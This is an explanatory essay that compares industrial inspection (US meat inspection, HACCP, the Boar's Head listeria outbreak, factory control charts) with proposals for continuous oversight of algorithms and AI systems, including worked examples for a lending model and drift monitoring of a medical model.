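# Industrial inspection regimes and the continuous oversight of AI systems

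## What industrial inspection is, and how it came to be proposed for algorithms

Industrial inspection is the direct examination of a product, a process or a site by someone with the right to look and a standard to judge by. Governments inspect slaughterhouses, chemical plants, banks and nuclear power stations, often while they are operating, and in many industries an inspector who finds a serious fault can halt production. Since at least 2016, researchers have proposed similar arrangements for algorithms that make or shape decisions about people. More recent proposals would cover the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

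### Inspection, audit and certification

People use these words interchangeably in everyday speech. *Enhancing Food Safety* (2010), the National Academies' review of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said that notions of "inspection" vary widely and that few people understand what an FDA inspection entails.

A chip factory illustrates the differences between inspection, audit, certification and continuous inspection. The factory builds circuits layer by layer on thin silicon discs called wafers. An engineer inspects a wafer by measuring its lines and comparing them with the specification. An audit is a structured check of records, claims and practices against stated criteria, usually at intervals. An auditor might come once a year to see whether the engineers took the measurements that the factory's procedures require. For certification, a recognised body may then formally state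 that the factory or its product met a named standard on the day it was checked. Continuous inspection happens while the process runs, through inspectors who are present, a stream of data, or both. Chipmakers practise a version called in-line metrology. As Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* explains, a test at the end of the line shows only that a wafer failed, while measuring at each step lets engineers find out which step went wrong in time to act.

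An inspection regime needs a standard, access to the thing inspected, a way to measure it, an inspector independent of the producer, and the power to act on the result. The chip engineer has most of these but works for the factory, so a customer or a government may want someone else to inspect the chips as well.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, drew a similar list from case studies of seven US regimes that enforce security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Their four elements are an overseer with authority and expertise, a set of requirements, a means of verifying compliance, and a means of enforcement. They found that where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied and security gaps were more frequent.

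Even an inspector who comes every day is limited to what the standard covers. Sethi (2025), in *Broadening Slaughterhouse Inspections*, recounts that before a deadly fire at a US meat plant in 1991, the daily meat inspector had approved locking a door, ostensibly to keep out flies. The inspector's job was to protect the food, while the workers' safety was the responsibility of a different agency, whose inspections Sethi calls "never-present".

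### Three meanings of "continuous"

The US Department of Agriculture calls its meat inspection continuous because nobody may slaughter an animal for human food unless an inspector is present. Wikipedia's *Continuous inspection* notes that the department also uses the word more loosely, for processing plants that an inspector visits only once a day.

Engineers more often apply the word "continuous" to data, meaning a steady flow of measurements from instruments or logs, which someone may read from far away. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues use the word in a similar sense when they write that adverse event reporting would allow continuous monitoring of AI. Developers and users would file structured reports of things that went wrong, as people in healthcare and transport already do.

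Oversight can also be continuous in the sense that every change triggers a new inspection. A plant that replaces a valve reviews the design again before restarting, but nobody needs to watch the plant between changes.

Each arrangement can miss problems. An inspector on the floor sees only what a person can notice in the time available. A data stream covers only what somebody chose to measure, and the company often owns the instruments. Re-inspection after changes depends on someone recognising and declaring the change, and it misses cases, common in software, where the product stays the same but the conditions around it change.

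### The software to be inspected

Bunnell (2021) defines an algorithm as a sequence of instructions for performing calculations or solving problems, and an automated decision system as technology that aids or replaces human decision-making. American police forces, courts and child welfare agencies use such systems, as do lenders to score credit and employers to screen job applicants. Programmers write the rules for some of these systems, but many others use machine learning. Developers gather past cases, such as old loans and records of who repaid them, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a statistical model until its predictions fit those cases. A bank then deploys the model by connecting it to real loan applications. Later it may retrain the model on newer loans or change the score above which it lends.

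A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can be used for many tasks rather than one kind of decision. Its developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, often including images and computer code. They then train it on examples, ratings and tasks with checkable answers so that it follows instructions. Users reach the model through a chat window, and other firms build products on it through a programming interface. An update may be a new model, revised standing instructions, a new filter, or a new tool, such as the ability to run code. A general-purpose model can also become a decision system. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gives the example of recruiters who trust GPT-4 to screen CVs.

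*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) distinguishes scrutiny of an algorithm before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. It also separates the stage that a rule governs from the stage at which a regulator checks compliance. For example, a rule might forbid certain training data, while the regulator looks for breaches only in the finished system's decisions. Inspecting a factory while it runs corresponds to scrutiny after deployment. The main reason for wanting such scrutiny, given by Gailmard and colleagues, is that many risks of general-purpose models depend on context and may become apparent only in use. Testing of the most advanced models has mostly happened before deployment. Tech Policy Press likens this testing to an end-of-line test on a process that ships a product every six months.

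Inspection also differs from what European regulators mean by human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) uses the term for the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. That operator usually works for the organisation running the system, and so is part of what an inspector would inspect. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied the oversight of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and concluded that a human in the loop is not enough.

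### Shneiderman's proposal

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland known for his work on user interfaces, made the comparison with industry in a November 2016 opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He argued that faulty, biased or malicious algorithms call for independent oversight, and described three forms of it that other fields already had.

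Planning oversight happens before anyone builds the system. In Science Friday's radio interview *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, Shneiderman compared it to a zoning board reviewing the plans for a house. A building inspector then visits the house and issues a certificate of occupancy. Shneiderman wanted the same for widely used algorithms that could do damage.

Continuous monitoring comes next, and Shneiderman gave several reasons for it. Inspectors who keep returning to a producer learn its production methods, and they can tell their peers about the problems they find. They can also run regular tests, which matters when new data differ from the data the developers used. Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars, banks*, which reported on a later Shneiderman lecture, gave an example of that danger. A Stanford program had outperformed dermatologists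 at spotting skin cancer in photographs, but its training pictures showed predominantly white skin, so it might miss cancers in patients with darker skin. Only the first two reasons call for a person who knows the site, since a stream of data, or a test that starts whenever the inputs shift, could serve the third. The distinction matters because continuous monitoring is expensive, as Shneiderman conceded.

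His article mistakenly credits meat inspection to the FDA. The Department of Agriculture does that work, and federal law requires its inspectors to be present at all times during slaughter (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2014). In *Algorithmic Accountability*, the slides for a talk at the Alan Turing Institute in London, Shneiderman (2017) instead used the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as his example of continuous monitoring.

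The last form, retrospective analysis, follows a disaster. Shneiderman's model was the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and publishes its findings. He told Science Friday that he wanted independent, public reviews of algorithmic failures, with recommendations for improvement. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department first released all its accident reports after a 1931 plane crash killed the football coach Knute Rockne, and how a senator's death in another crash in 1935 led to an independent Air Safety Board. The NTSB began work in 1967 and has since investigated more than 153,000 aviation accidents.

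In the London lecture, Shneiderman called for a National Algorithm Safety Board to provide both ongoing and retrospective oversight. In his slides, he also asked how independent the board would be, whether it could subpoena evidence, and whether it could enforce its recommendations. The NTSB can only make recommendations, so a board with the same powers would lack the authority to stop operations, which many factory inspectors have.

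Shneiderman later became more open to alternatives to a single board. Shneiderman (2020), in *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, listed fifteen structures, ten for software teams and their companies and five for independent oversight of an industry. Shneiderman (2023), in *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?*, asked whether existing agencies might do this work, or whether accounting firms and insurers could contribute.

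### What older industries could teach

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) drew on aerospace, medical devices and finance to design an audit that a company could carry out on its own AI systems before launch. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. From aerospace, the paper took traceability, the practice of linking each part of a design to the requirement behind it, and failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work through the ways a design could fail. From medical devices, it took the design history file, a record of every stage of development with a hazard analysis that the company must keep up to date. From finance, it took the role of the internal auditor, who typically has unrestricted access to people and records.

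Part of their case for constant vigilance is mathematical. Suppose that the probability of a catastrophe in successive periods is p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and that the periods are independent. The chance of getting through n periods unharmed is then

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) ≤ e^−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ).

If the small risks in each period add up without limit, the chance of never having a catastrophe falls to zero. Raji and colleagues cite the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, which formalise this. At one accident per two million flights, the airline rate they quote, the chance of at least one accident is about 63% over two million flights and above 99% over ten million. If the risk per period instead falls so quickly that the sum never exceeds 0.1, the chance of ever having a catastrophe is at most 10%. Any constant risk, however small, therefore leads to a catastrophe eventually, so the risk has to keep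 falling. Whether inspection reduces the risk is an empirical question.

The audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. In the first two, the auditors establish what the system is for, who built it and how it might cause harm. They then gather the documents, test the system and weigh the results, and they may advise the company to abandon the product. The software engineering standard that Raji and colleagues quote defines an audit as an "independent evaluation", but their auditors are employees of the company. Raji and colleagues accepted this to gain access, pointing out that an outside auditor often sees only a model's outputs because companies protect training data and intermediate versions as trade secrets. They illustrated the method with two invented clients, one commissioning a child abuse screening tool and the other a photo booth that detects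 smiles, so the article shows how such an audit would proceed but not how many faults it would catch.

They also acknowledged that the comparison with older industries has limits. Aerospace and medical engineers work from written requirements, while AI developers move in quick iterations and may never write the requirements down. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are hard to interpret and harder to relate to any requirement. Training also mixes data sources, so developers cannot isolate the effect of an improvement, a problem known as "Change Anything Change Everything". This makes it harder to re-inspect a system after a change. An engineer who replaces a valve can often review only the valve and whatever it connects to, but a retrained model may behave differently anywhere. The documentation problem has also lasted. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any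 AUC*, still count the traceability of requirements and responsibilities among the lessons of past industrial accidents that AI developers have yet to learn.

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces safety audits to the factories of nineteenth-century Britain, where accidents were common and workers formed unions to demand better conditions. Safety auditors use interviews and checklists to compare a business's practices with its own policies and the law. They focus mainly on the organisation's safety culture because, on the account Mökander follows, most accidents in engineered systems stem from flawed requirements or mishandling rather than broken components. He adds that no audit is stronger than the institutions behind it, and that AI did not yet have bodies comparable to those that certify safety auditors and enforce their findings.

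Mökander reports mixed results from audits. Food safety audits can reduce incidents but never eliminate them. An audit can become a box-ticking exercise, and the false sense of security this creates may make accidents more likely. Auditors also depend on the cooperation of the people they audit and often struggle to get the evidence they need. He expects AI auditors to have the same difficulty because of intellectual property and privacy law.

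### How inspectors got the right to enter

Government inspectors in the United States depend much less on goodwill. *Regulatory Monitors*, the legal scholar Rory Van Loo's 2019 study of all nineteen large federal regulators, defines monitoring authority as the power to collect nonpublic information from firms regularly, without suspicion of wrongdoing. Van Loo traces how Congress has extended this power piece by piece since the Civil War, often after a crisis. After Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) exposed filth in the meatpacking industry, lawmakers had the Department of Agriculture inspect it. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created a bureau with the first federal mandate to examine mortgage servicers and payday lenders routinely. The government doubled the number of offshore energy inspectors after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010.

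These officials hold considerable power. Police officers generally need a warrant or probable cause to enter private premises, but an environmental inspector can enter without any suspicion if the visit is part of a "general neutral administrative plan". Some inspectors can order the immediate shutdown of a drilling operation or a food plant. Others can put pressure on a firm simply by inspecting it more often, since frequent inspections are a burden. Van Loo also found weaknesses in the system: the public rarely sees inspectors' decisions, courts often cannot review them, and a president or an agency head can expand or shrink the whole function with little notice.

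Some have since proposed extending this authority to software. Georgetown Law (2024) recommended that companies design digital systems so that regulators can verify compliance, that agencies be able to fine or reorganise companies that obstruct monitoring, and that the federal government set up an oversight board to support the agencies' work. It also called for safeguards, seldom needed in meat inspection, to keep the information monitors collect out of unrelated criminal, immigration and national security investigations.

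## Slaughterhouses: inspectors on the production line

The US Department of Agriculture can close a slaughterhouse by withdrawing its inspectors because, with minor exceptions, nobody may slaughter animals for sale without an inspector present. Other regulators usually have to bring some action against a business before they can close it. Congress created this inspection requirement in the Federal Meat Inspection Act of 1906, which followed the publication of *The Jungle*, and passed a similar law for poultry in 1957. The department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) enforces both laws.

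### From the holding pen to the mark of inspection

Inspectors first look at the live animals. As FSIS explains in *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System* (2026), animals that show symptoms of disease must go to slaughter separately. Inspectors then examine every carcass and its parts. On a pig line, they stand at fixed positions while the heads, internal organs and carcasses move past, and they look for abscesses, swollen lymph nodes and smears of faeces. They condemn whatever is "adulterated", a legal term that covers diseased or contaminated meat and meat from insanitary conditions that may have made it harmful. An inspector can therefore reject meat because of insanitary conditions without proving that it would make anyone ill.

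Meat that passes receives the mark of inspection, a stamp or label with the plant's number. Companies may not ship meat across state lines for sale without it, but shoppers cannot check whether the mark is genuine. In September 2026 a North Carolina company recalled 167,639 pounds of pork, beef and goat that it had produced without federal inspection and sold under a fake mark, according to Food Safety News' *More than 83 tons of meat recalled because of fake inspections* (2026).

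An inspector who finds a fault writes a noncompliance record, and the plant has to correct it. The inspector can also tag a dirty machine to bar its use, or slow or stop the line. For wider failures, FSIS can withhold the mark of inspection, which leaves the plant with meat it cannot sell. It can also suspend inspection, which shuts down whatever part of the plant the suspension covers. In urgent cases FSIS can act without warning. Otherwise, it gives the plant notice and a chance to respond.

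The law is looser for plants that only process meat, such as those that make sausages or sliced ham. An inspector must visit at least once per shift but need not stay, and one inspector may cover several plants in a day. Inspectors spend much of each visit checking the plant's own records.

### The seven principles of HACCP

Inspectors can find tumours and abscesses by sight and touch, but they cannot detect bacteria that way. In 1993 undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box, contaminated with a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, killed four children, although the beef had passed inspection. In July 1996 FSIS issued a rule requiring every meat and poultry plant to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a system the food company Pillsbury had developed in the 1960s with NASA and the US Army to make food for astronauts. Pillsbury's engineers had found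 that testing enough finished meals to be sure of their safety would use up most of the meals, so they controlled the production process instead.

HACCP has seven principles, shown here for a plant that cooks sausages:

1. Analyse the hazards. The plant lists what could make the sausages unsafe at each step, such as *Salmonella* in the raw pork or metal from a grinder.
2. Identify the critical control points, the steps where the plant can prevent a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. Cooking is one.
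3. Set a critical limit for each point, a measurable value that separates safe from unsafe. The centre of every sausage might have to reach 71 °C.
4. Monitor the limit. A worker puts a probe into sausages from each batch.
5. Decide in advance on corrective action. If a batch reaches only 66 °C, the plant holds it, cooks it again or destroys it, and finds out what went wrong with the oven.
6. Verify that the system works, for example by calibrating the probe and testing cooked sausages for bacteria.
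7. Keep records of all of this.

The plant writes a food safety plan, and the inspector checks whether the plan is adequate and whether the plant follows it. Critical limits, such as a minimum cooking temperature, make this possible. Microbiologists have measured how quickly heat kills *Salmonella*, so a temperature reading can replace a test of the sausage, and the company and the inspector can agree on what the reading means.

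The power to stop production is weaker when the science ties a test result less firmly to the plant's own conduct. The 1996 rule also limited how often *Salmonella* could turn up in samples of raw meat. When a Texas beef grinder called Supreme Beef failed three rounds of these tests, the department moved to withdraw its inspectors. The company sued, arguing that the bacteria had arrived in the meat it bought. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that failing the tests did not prove that the plant was insanitary, and the department could no longer close a plant for that reason alone.

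### Company sorters and faster lines

HACCP also gave FSIS a reason to move inspectors away from the line. If bacteria are the main danger, an inspector may do more good by checking sanitation and taking samples than by looking at carcasses. In 1997 the agency began a pilot in 20 chicken, five turkey and five pig plants, in which company employees sorted the carcasses and trimmed off defects. The inspectors' union sued, and in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the law requires government inspectors to examine the carcasses themselves, not just watch company employees do it. FSIS then put an inspector at the end of each line, after the sorters, and the court accepted this in 2002.

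The pilot grew into two optional systems, one for poultry in 2014 and one for pigs in 2019. Under the poultry system, set out in the Federal Register's *Modernization of Poultry Slaughter Inspection* (2014), each line has one inspector who looks at birds and one who does other checks away from the line. FSIS argues that the inspector on the line can work faster because the sorters have already removed most of the bad birds. The speed limits in FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026) and in its proposal for pigs indicate how much faster.

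| Line | Maximum speed | Time per carcass for each inspector on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens, older system with four inspectors | 140 a minute | 1.7 seconds |
| Chickens, 2014 system with one inspector | 140 a minute | 0.43 seconds |
| Chickens, plants with waivers, and the 2026 proposal for all plants in the 2014 system | 175 a minute | 0.34 seconds |
| Pigs, 2019 system | 1,106 an hour | 3.3 seconds |
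| Pigs, plants with waivers | up to 1,450 an hour | 2.5 seconds |
| Pigs, 2026 proposal | no fixed limit | depends on the plant |

The 2019 rule had abolished the speed limit for pig slaughter. A meatpackers' union sued, and in 2021 a federal court in Minnesota restored the limit because FSIS had invited comments on workers' safety and then disregarded them. The agency then granted waivers to six plants, which slaughtered about 19% of the country's market pigs in 2024. In February 2026 it proposed abolishing the limit again. It also wants to stop asking plants for a yearly statement that they monitor working conditions, arguing that another agency is responsible for workers' safety. Sethi criticised this same division of duties in the case of the locked door. According to FSIS, company sorters in the pig system no longer have to cut open lymph nodes and feel the organs under a rule in force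 since July 2026.

The proposal replaces the speed limit with "process control". A plant may run its lines at any speed while it keeps control, and the inspector in charge may slow the line if the plant loses control or if carcasses go by too fast to inspect. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) presents this as affirming the inspector's authority. In the Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026), consumer groups call the standard "vague and ill-defined". They have a point, since FSIS defines process control as a food safety system "performing as intended to consistently control hazards" and sets no numerical limit in that definition. Plants do set numerical limits for their own bacterial tests, but an inspector who wants to slow a line has to rely on judgement, and slowing it costs the company money. FSIS estimates that faster pig lines would be worth between $111 million and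 $418 million a year to the industry. In *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry*, the Meat Institute, the industry's trade association, expects part of that gain to reach shoppers through lower prices.

### Evidence on the newer systems

The benefit of inspection itself is hard to measure because there are almost no uninspected slaughterhouses for comparison. The available studies compare one form of inspection with another, and FSIS carried out or commissioned most of them.

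For pigs, the agency compared the six plants with waivers against large plants under traditional inspection. Between March 2022 and February 2025, inspectors found general sanitation violations in 0.73% of checks at the faster plants and 5.86% at the traditional ones. The faster plants had slightly higher violation rates for HACCP record-keeping (0.15% against 0.10%) and for monitoring and corrective action (0.15% against 0.05%). *Salmonella* was detected on 1.63% of their carcasses, close to the 1.66% found in a national survey in 2010 and 2011.

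These figures make it unlikely that faster lines caused a large deterioration, but they cannot rule out a smaller one. The six plants volunteered, and FSIS admitted only plants with a clean recent record. The rate of recorded violations also depends on how inspectors look for them, not only on how clean the plant is. The earlier pilot is even weaker evidence, because its five pig plants averaged 1,099 pigs an hour in 2013, below the limit that FSIS now wants to abolish.

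The main study of chickens has a similar weakness. Louis Cox analysed data from 97 plants for FSIS and reported in 2021 that those with permission to exceed 140 birds a minute did not have a significantly higher rate of *Salmonella*. But plants could get that permission only if they already met the agency's *Salmonella* standard, so faster lines could have raised their rates without making them higher than those of other plants. Several of them also ran at 140 to 160 birds a minute, well short of 175. A better test would follow the same plants before and after they sped up.

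The evidence on workers is somewhat more direct. Researchers from the University of California, San Francisco, studied 574 workers at the six pig plants. At five plants, faster lines reduced the risk of muscle and joint injuries or made no difference, and at one they increased it. The number of pieces each worker handled per minute mattered more. A plant can hold that number steady by hiring more workers, but it cannot hire more government inspectors to keep their workload steady.

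### The Boar's Head outbreak

In 2024, ten people died of listeriosis from liverwurst made at a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia. The infection, caused by the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes*, is especially dangerous to old people. FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) reports 61 cases in 19 states, 60 hospitalizations and a median patient age of 78. The plant made ham, bologna, frankfurters and other meat products that people eat without further cooking. *Listeria* can grow at refrigerator temperatures, and the legal limit for it in such products is zero.

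Inspectors had been recording problems there for years. They wrote 69 noncompliance records between 1 August 2023 and 2 August 2024, according to MEAT+POULTRY's *USDA reports Boar’s Head plant with ‘inadequate sanitation practices’* (2025). They found meat and fat from the previous day on equipment that was supposed to be clean, cracked floors that could hold water, and condensation dripping onto exposed meat. In one case, a fan was blowing the condensation onto the products. They also recorded live and dead insects, mildew, and black and green mould, according to Audacy's *'Inadequate sanitation practices' at Boar's Head contributed to deadly listeria outbreak*. *Boar's Head inspection documents show years of safety problems preceded outbreak* (Beach, 2026) describes further documents that extend the history of violations.

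The plant kept running because inspectors and their supervisors treated the violations one at a time. Each time inspectors recorded a violation, the plant had to restore sanitary conditions, and doing so closed the matter. FSIS could already suspend a plant for recurring violations, but no rule specified how many violations justified suspension. The agency concluded in its review that inspectors should also have considered whether the violations together pointed to a wider failure, and that they needed better training and tools to do so. A more thorough assessment in 2022 had been a chance to see the pattern, but it ended with the line "No follow up visit is necessary," which Bill Marler, a food poisoning lawyer, quotes in *Has FSIS been "asleep at the switch" since 2022?*

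FSIS ran laboratory tests on the plant's products once a month, its highest routine frequency, and never discovered the problem. Twelve tests a year are too few to reliably find occasional contamination. If one package in a hundred had carried *Listeria*, twelve random tests would have had an 89% chance of missing it. HACCP was also of limited help, since meat can reach the right temperature in the oven and then pick up the bacterium from its surroundings. Plants can add a treatment after cooking or an ingredient that slows the bacterium's growth, but Jarratt relied on cleaning alone, and inspectors kept finding fault with its cleaning.

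The discovery came from outside the plant. Public health officials linked the illnesses to sliced deli meat, and FSIS opened an investigation on 12 July 2024. On 25 July Maryland's health department confirmed *Listeria* in an unopened package of liverwurst from a shop, and FSIS stopped production on the liverwurst line the same day by suspending inspection there. Genetic sequencing then matched the bacteria in the package to those in the patients. FSIS had meanwhile taken 81 samples in the plant. The only positive one came from a pallet jack that workers moved between the raw and ready-to-eat areas. On 29 July, four days after stopping the liverwurst line, the agency suspended inspection of the whole plant. Boar's Head recalled more than seven million pounds of meat and in September closed the plant indefinitely.

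The inspectors at Jarratt worked for the state of Virginia, under an agreement that lets states inspect some plants on the federal government's behalf. FSIS says that they had the same training and duties as federal inspectors, so their employer does not obviously explain the failure. WUSF (2025) reported that members of Congress blamed federal officials for not acting on the repeated violations. Henderson (2024) reported in *Following Deadly Listeria Outbreak, USDA Launches Internal Investigation* that the department's inspector general had opened an investigation into the agency's conduct. The Justice Department also considered criminal charges. In July 2026, Marler (2026) wrote in *Publisher's Platform* that he had asked the department for the status of the criminal investigation and had received 78 pages that did not include it.

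Since then, FSIS has had its inspectors check each ready-to-eat plant every week for warning signs such as leaking roofs, new construction and positive results in the company's own tests, and supervisors review the findings for patterns. The agency also tried out swabbing surfaces inside plants and is extending the programme nationwide, according to Food Safety Magazine's *USDA-FSIS to Roll Out Listeria Environmental Sampling Program Nationwide at RTE Facilities*. In October 2026 it announced more testing at deli counters (Beach 2026, *USDA to expand testing at deli counters*). When Boar's Head arranged to reopen Jarratt, FSIS took over the inspections from the state and promised 90 days of closer monitoring, Food Safety Magazine reported.

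### A hazard analysis for a lender

HACCP is not specific to meat, so one can try it on a decision system. Suppose a lender uses a model that scores each loan applicant from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to repay. The lender approves everyone above 80, refuses everyone below 60, and sends the rest to a loan officer.

The hazard analysis would list the ways this could hurt people. The file might contain another person's debts. The model might underrate applicants with unusual careers, or have learned from loans made when the economy was stronger. The loan officer might go along with the score without question. Three steps in the process look like critical control points.

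| Control point | Limit the lender can write down | Question with no agreed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Data intake | No score unless name, birth date and tax number all match and the income figure is under 90 days old | How many mistakes may remain in the records that do match? |
| Score threshold | The threshold in use is the one that the credit committee approved | How many people who would have repaid may the lender refuse, and may the rate differ between groups? |
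| Human review | At most 12 files an hour for each officer, with a written reason for every refusal | How often should a good officer disagree with the score? |

A program could monitor every limit in the middle column, much as a probe monitors an oven. These limits show whether the process ran as the lender designed it, but not whether the decisions were right. Sausages are different because heating them to 71 °C both meets the process limit and kills the bacteria.

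Part of the difficulty is that the lender learns whether the people it approved repay, but never whether the people it refused would have repaid. The rest is a conflict between reasonable limits, which a small calculation shows.

A lender has two groups of 1,000 applicants. In group A 800 would repay, and in group B 500 would. In both groups, the lender decides to approve 90% of those who would repay and to allow 10% of its loans to go bad. It meets both limits by approving 720 people who repay and 80 who default in group A, and 450 who repay and 50 who default in group B. But 40% of the 200 people in group A who would default get a loan, compared with 10% of the 500 in group B. An inspector who wanted equal treatment of equally risky people would find a violation. Collecting better data on the refused applicants would not remove the conflict. As long as the groups repay at different rates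 and some loans go bad, the lender cannot equalise the approval rate for people who would repay, the approval rate for people who would default, and the share of loans that go bad.

American employment regulators adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that comes closer to a critical limit. They treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination. The lender approved 80% of group A and 50% of group B, a ratio of 0.63, so it would fail. The rule was written for hiring, though, and failing it is a reason to investigate rather than proof of discrimination. A legislature could choose such a limit for loans or benefits, but it would have to decide what is fair, which laboratory tests cannot determine.

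The remaining principles carry over with fewer problems. For corrective action, the lender could stop automatic decisions when the system breaches a limit, pass the files to loan officers, and reopen every case since the last successful check. It would need records of the data, model version, score and threshold behind each decision. Reopening a case does not always undo the harm, particularly with benefits, since a family that wrongly lost a month's support may already have lost its home. To verify the system, the lender could approve a few randomly chosen applicants who scored below the threshold and see whether they repay. A benefits office could have caseworkers decide some cases without seeing the score.

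### Inspecting every decision

Shneiderman's proposal for continuous monitoring raises the question of how many decisions an inspector of algorithms could review. A chicken inspector who checks 140 birds a minute sees 8,400 an hour. If a large online lender made a million decisions a day, fifteen people working at that speed could glance at them all in an eight-hour day. But a glance at a loan file reveals very little, and at five minutes a file, the lender would need more than 10,000 reviewers.

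The volume of decisions matters more than the speed of the computer. A county office that handles 500 benefit applications a day could have six caseworkers read every one, however quickly the software scored them. The office doesn't have to send out decisions as fast as the software produces them, and an overseer could have the power to slow them down, as the inspector in charge can slow the line at a pig slaughterhouse.

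Where the volume is too great for people to inspect, software would have to do it. The meat industry has begun to discuss the same step. In *Fabricating the line between humans and AI*, Stevens (2025), a lawyer for food companies, imagines cameras and AI examining every carcass while inspectors supervise the system and look closely at whatever it flags. The department has not adopted this. Under the reasoning in *Glickman*, an inspector who only supervised the cameras would not be inspecting carcasses, so Congress might have to change the law first. No such law prevents software from checking decisions about loans and benefits. A program could check every decision against the written limits, and people could examine the cases it flags and a random sample of the others.

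Such a program would still miss what is absent from the file. A camera in a slaughterhouse points at the carcass, whereas a program that checks loan decisions reads the same records as the model. If those records give an applicant someone else's debts, neither the model nor the checker will detect the error, though the applicant would spot it at once. US law entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons, at least on request, so each of them can check one decision using knowledge that no official has. They cannot find out this way whether the lender refuses people like them unusually often, because that requires comparing many decisions.

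## Factory control charts: watching a medical algorithm for change

The inspectors at Boar's Head had no rule for deciding when separate violations added up to a wider failure. Manufacturers have had such rules since 1924, when Walter Shewhart, a physicist at the telephone equipment maker Western Electric, drew the first control chart. A control chart plots a measurement over time, with limits that separate ordinary variation from a real change. Statisticians have begun to adapt these charts to catch drift in medical algorithms. Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to the right answer, and it can make the model less accurate.

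### Ordinary variation and assignable causes

No process repeats itself exactly. A machine that fills bags of flour puts slightly too much in one and slightly too little in the next because of many small influences that nobody can trace individually. Shewhart called these chance causes. He called a fault that an engineer can find and fix, such as a worn nozzle, an assignable cause. An engineer who mistakes chance variation for a fault and readjusts the machine after every light bag makes the weights more variable. The opposite mistake leaves the worn nozzle in place.

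Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, applied this distinction to a hypothetical program that predicts a patient's blood pressure. Its manufacturer might promise predictions within 5 mmHg of the true value 95% of the time. The other 5% are ordinary variation, and a hospital that investigated each miss would waste its time. An assignable cause would be the hospital adopting new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, after which a patient's medication history may no longer predict the same pressure and misses may become more frequent.

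For an error rate, the chart works as follows. A model has a long-run error rate p, and each week doctors establish the right answer for n of its cases. Machine learning researchers call these labelled cases. Even if nothing changes, the weekly error rate will vary around p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). Shewhart set the limits three standard deviations away on either side:

p ± 3√(p(1−p)/n).

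A week outside the limits calls for an investigation, even if it falls below the lower limit, because a sudden improvement may mean somebody has stopped recording errors.

This chart judges each week on its own, much as the inspectors at Jarratt judged each violation. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published an alternative with a memory, in a paper titled *Continuous Inspection Schemes*. His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is

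S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k).

Here x(t) is the number of errors in week t, and k is an allowance between the number expected from a healthy model and the number that would be worrying. S rises in weeks with more than k errors and falls in weeks with fewer, but never below zero. The chart signals when S exceeds a threshold h. Several slightly bad weeks in a row can therefore set off an alarm even if none would alone.

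Medicine used such charts before it had AI to monitor. In *CGR-CUSUM*, Gomon, Nelissen and colleagues (2022) developed a version for outcomes that take time to appear and tried it on data from the Dutch register of joint replacements. They suggest using the same chart on factory production lines.

### How long an alarm takes

Suppose a diagnostic model's error rate rises overnight from 5% to 8%. With 400 labelled cases a week, one standard deviation is 1.09 percentage points, so the upper limit, three standard deviations above 5%, is 8.3%. An alarm therefore requires at least 34 errors in a week, and the model now averages 32. It has a 38% chance of reaching 34 in any given week, so the average wait for an alarm is 1/0.38, or 2.6 weeks.

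With 100 labelled cases a week, the error rate varies more by chance, so the limit has to be higher, at 11.5%. An algorithm that averages 8 errors a week will reach the 12 needed for an alarm in about one week in ten.

The table also gives results for a cumulative sum that starts from zero when the error rate rises. Its allowance k is 7% of the week's cases, and its threshold h is 5 errors.

| | 400 labelled cases a week | 100 labelled cases a week |
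|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart: upper limit | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| Shewhart chart: average wait for an alarm | 2.6 weeks | 9.7 weeks |
| Shewhart chart: average time between false alarms | 9.3 years | 4.5 years |
| Cumulative sum: average wait for an alarm | 2.2 weeks | 5.5 weeks |
| Cumulative sum: average time between false alarms | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The cumulative sum helps most where labels are scarce. With 100 cases a week, it nearly halves the time to detect a change, at almost the same rate of false alarms.

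These calculations do not use the number of patients the model handles. If the model reads 2,000 scans a week, the higher error rate causes 60 extra errors a week. On the Shewhart chart, about 160 extra errors would occur before the alarm with 400 labels a week, and about 580 with 100. Putting more scans through the model would raise these totals without shortening the wait, which requires checking more answers.

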